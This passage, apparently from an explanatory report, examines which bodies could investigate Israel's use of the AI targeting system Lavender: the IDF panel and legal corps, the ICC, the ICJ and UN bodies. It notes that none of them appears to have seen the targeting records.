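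The panel appointed by the IDF's chief of staff, which in December 2024 was looking into hundreds of strikes, has the most obvious route to the targeting files, but it belongs to the army it is examining. The Military Advocate General, the IDF's chief lawyer, decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The International Law Department, which advises on targets, is part of the Military Advocate General's corps, so the corps's lawyers could have to judge a procedure that their own colleagues had approved. The IDF's public statements on Lavender do not mention any findings about the check that a target was male.

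International proceedings have mostly dealt with other questions. According to Articles of War's *Conditionality and the ICC's Gallant "Starvation as a Method of Warfare" Charge* (2025), the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants on 21 November 2024 for Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant, Israel's former defence minister. The charges include using starvation as a method of warfare. The warrants were still secret in March 2025, so the public could not tell whether the prosecutor had obtained any targeting records.

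South Africa has accused Israel of genocide at the International Court of Justice. That case depends on whether Israel intended to destroy a group, so the judges could decide it without ruling on how officers verified individual targets. The same is true of a UN commission's conclusion in 2025, noted by Andersin, that Israel was committing genocide. A UN special committee addressed the subject more directly in November 2024, when it criticised AI-assisted targeting with minimal human oversight. Israel does not cooperate with that committee, so its members are very unlikely to have seen the IDF's files.

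The academic lawyers have had no better access. Schmitt worked from press reports, the IDF's explanations and conversations with targeting experts, while Wolf and Andersin relied mainly on published accounts. Andersin warns that secrecy may keep evidence from investigators, and that even people with access may find it hard to trace why software recommended someone. To examine a strike on a marked man, investigators would need his score, the threshold that day, the examples used to train the software and the name of the officer who approved him as a target.
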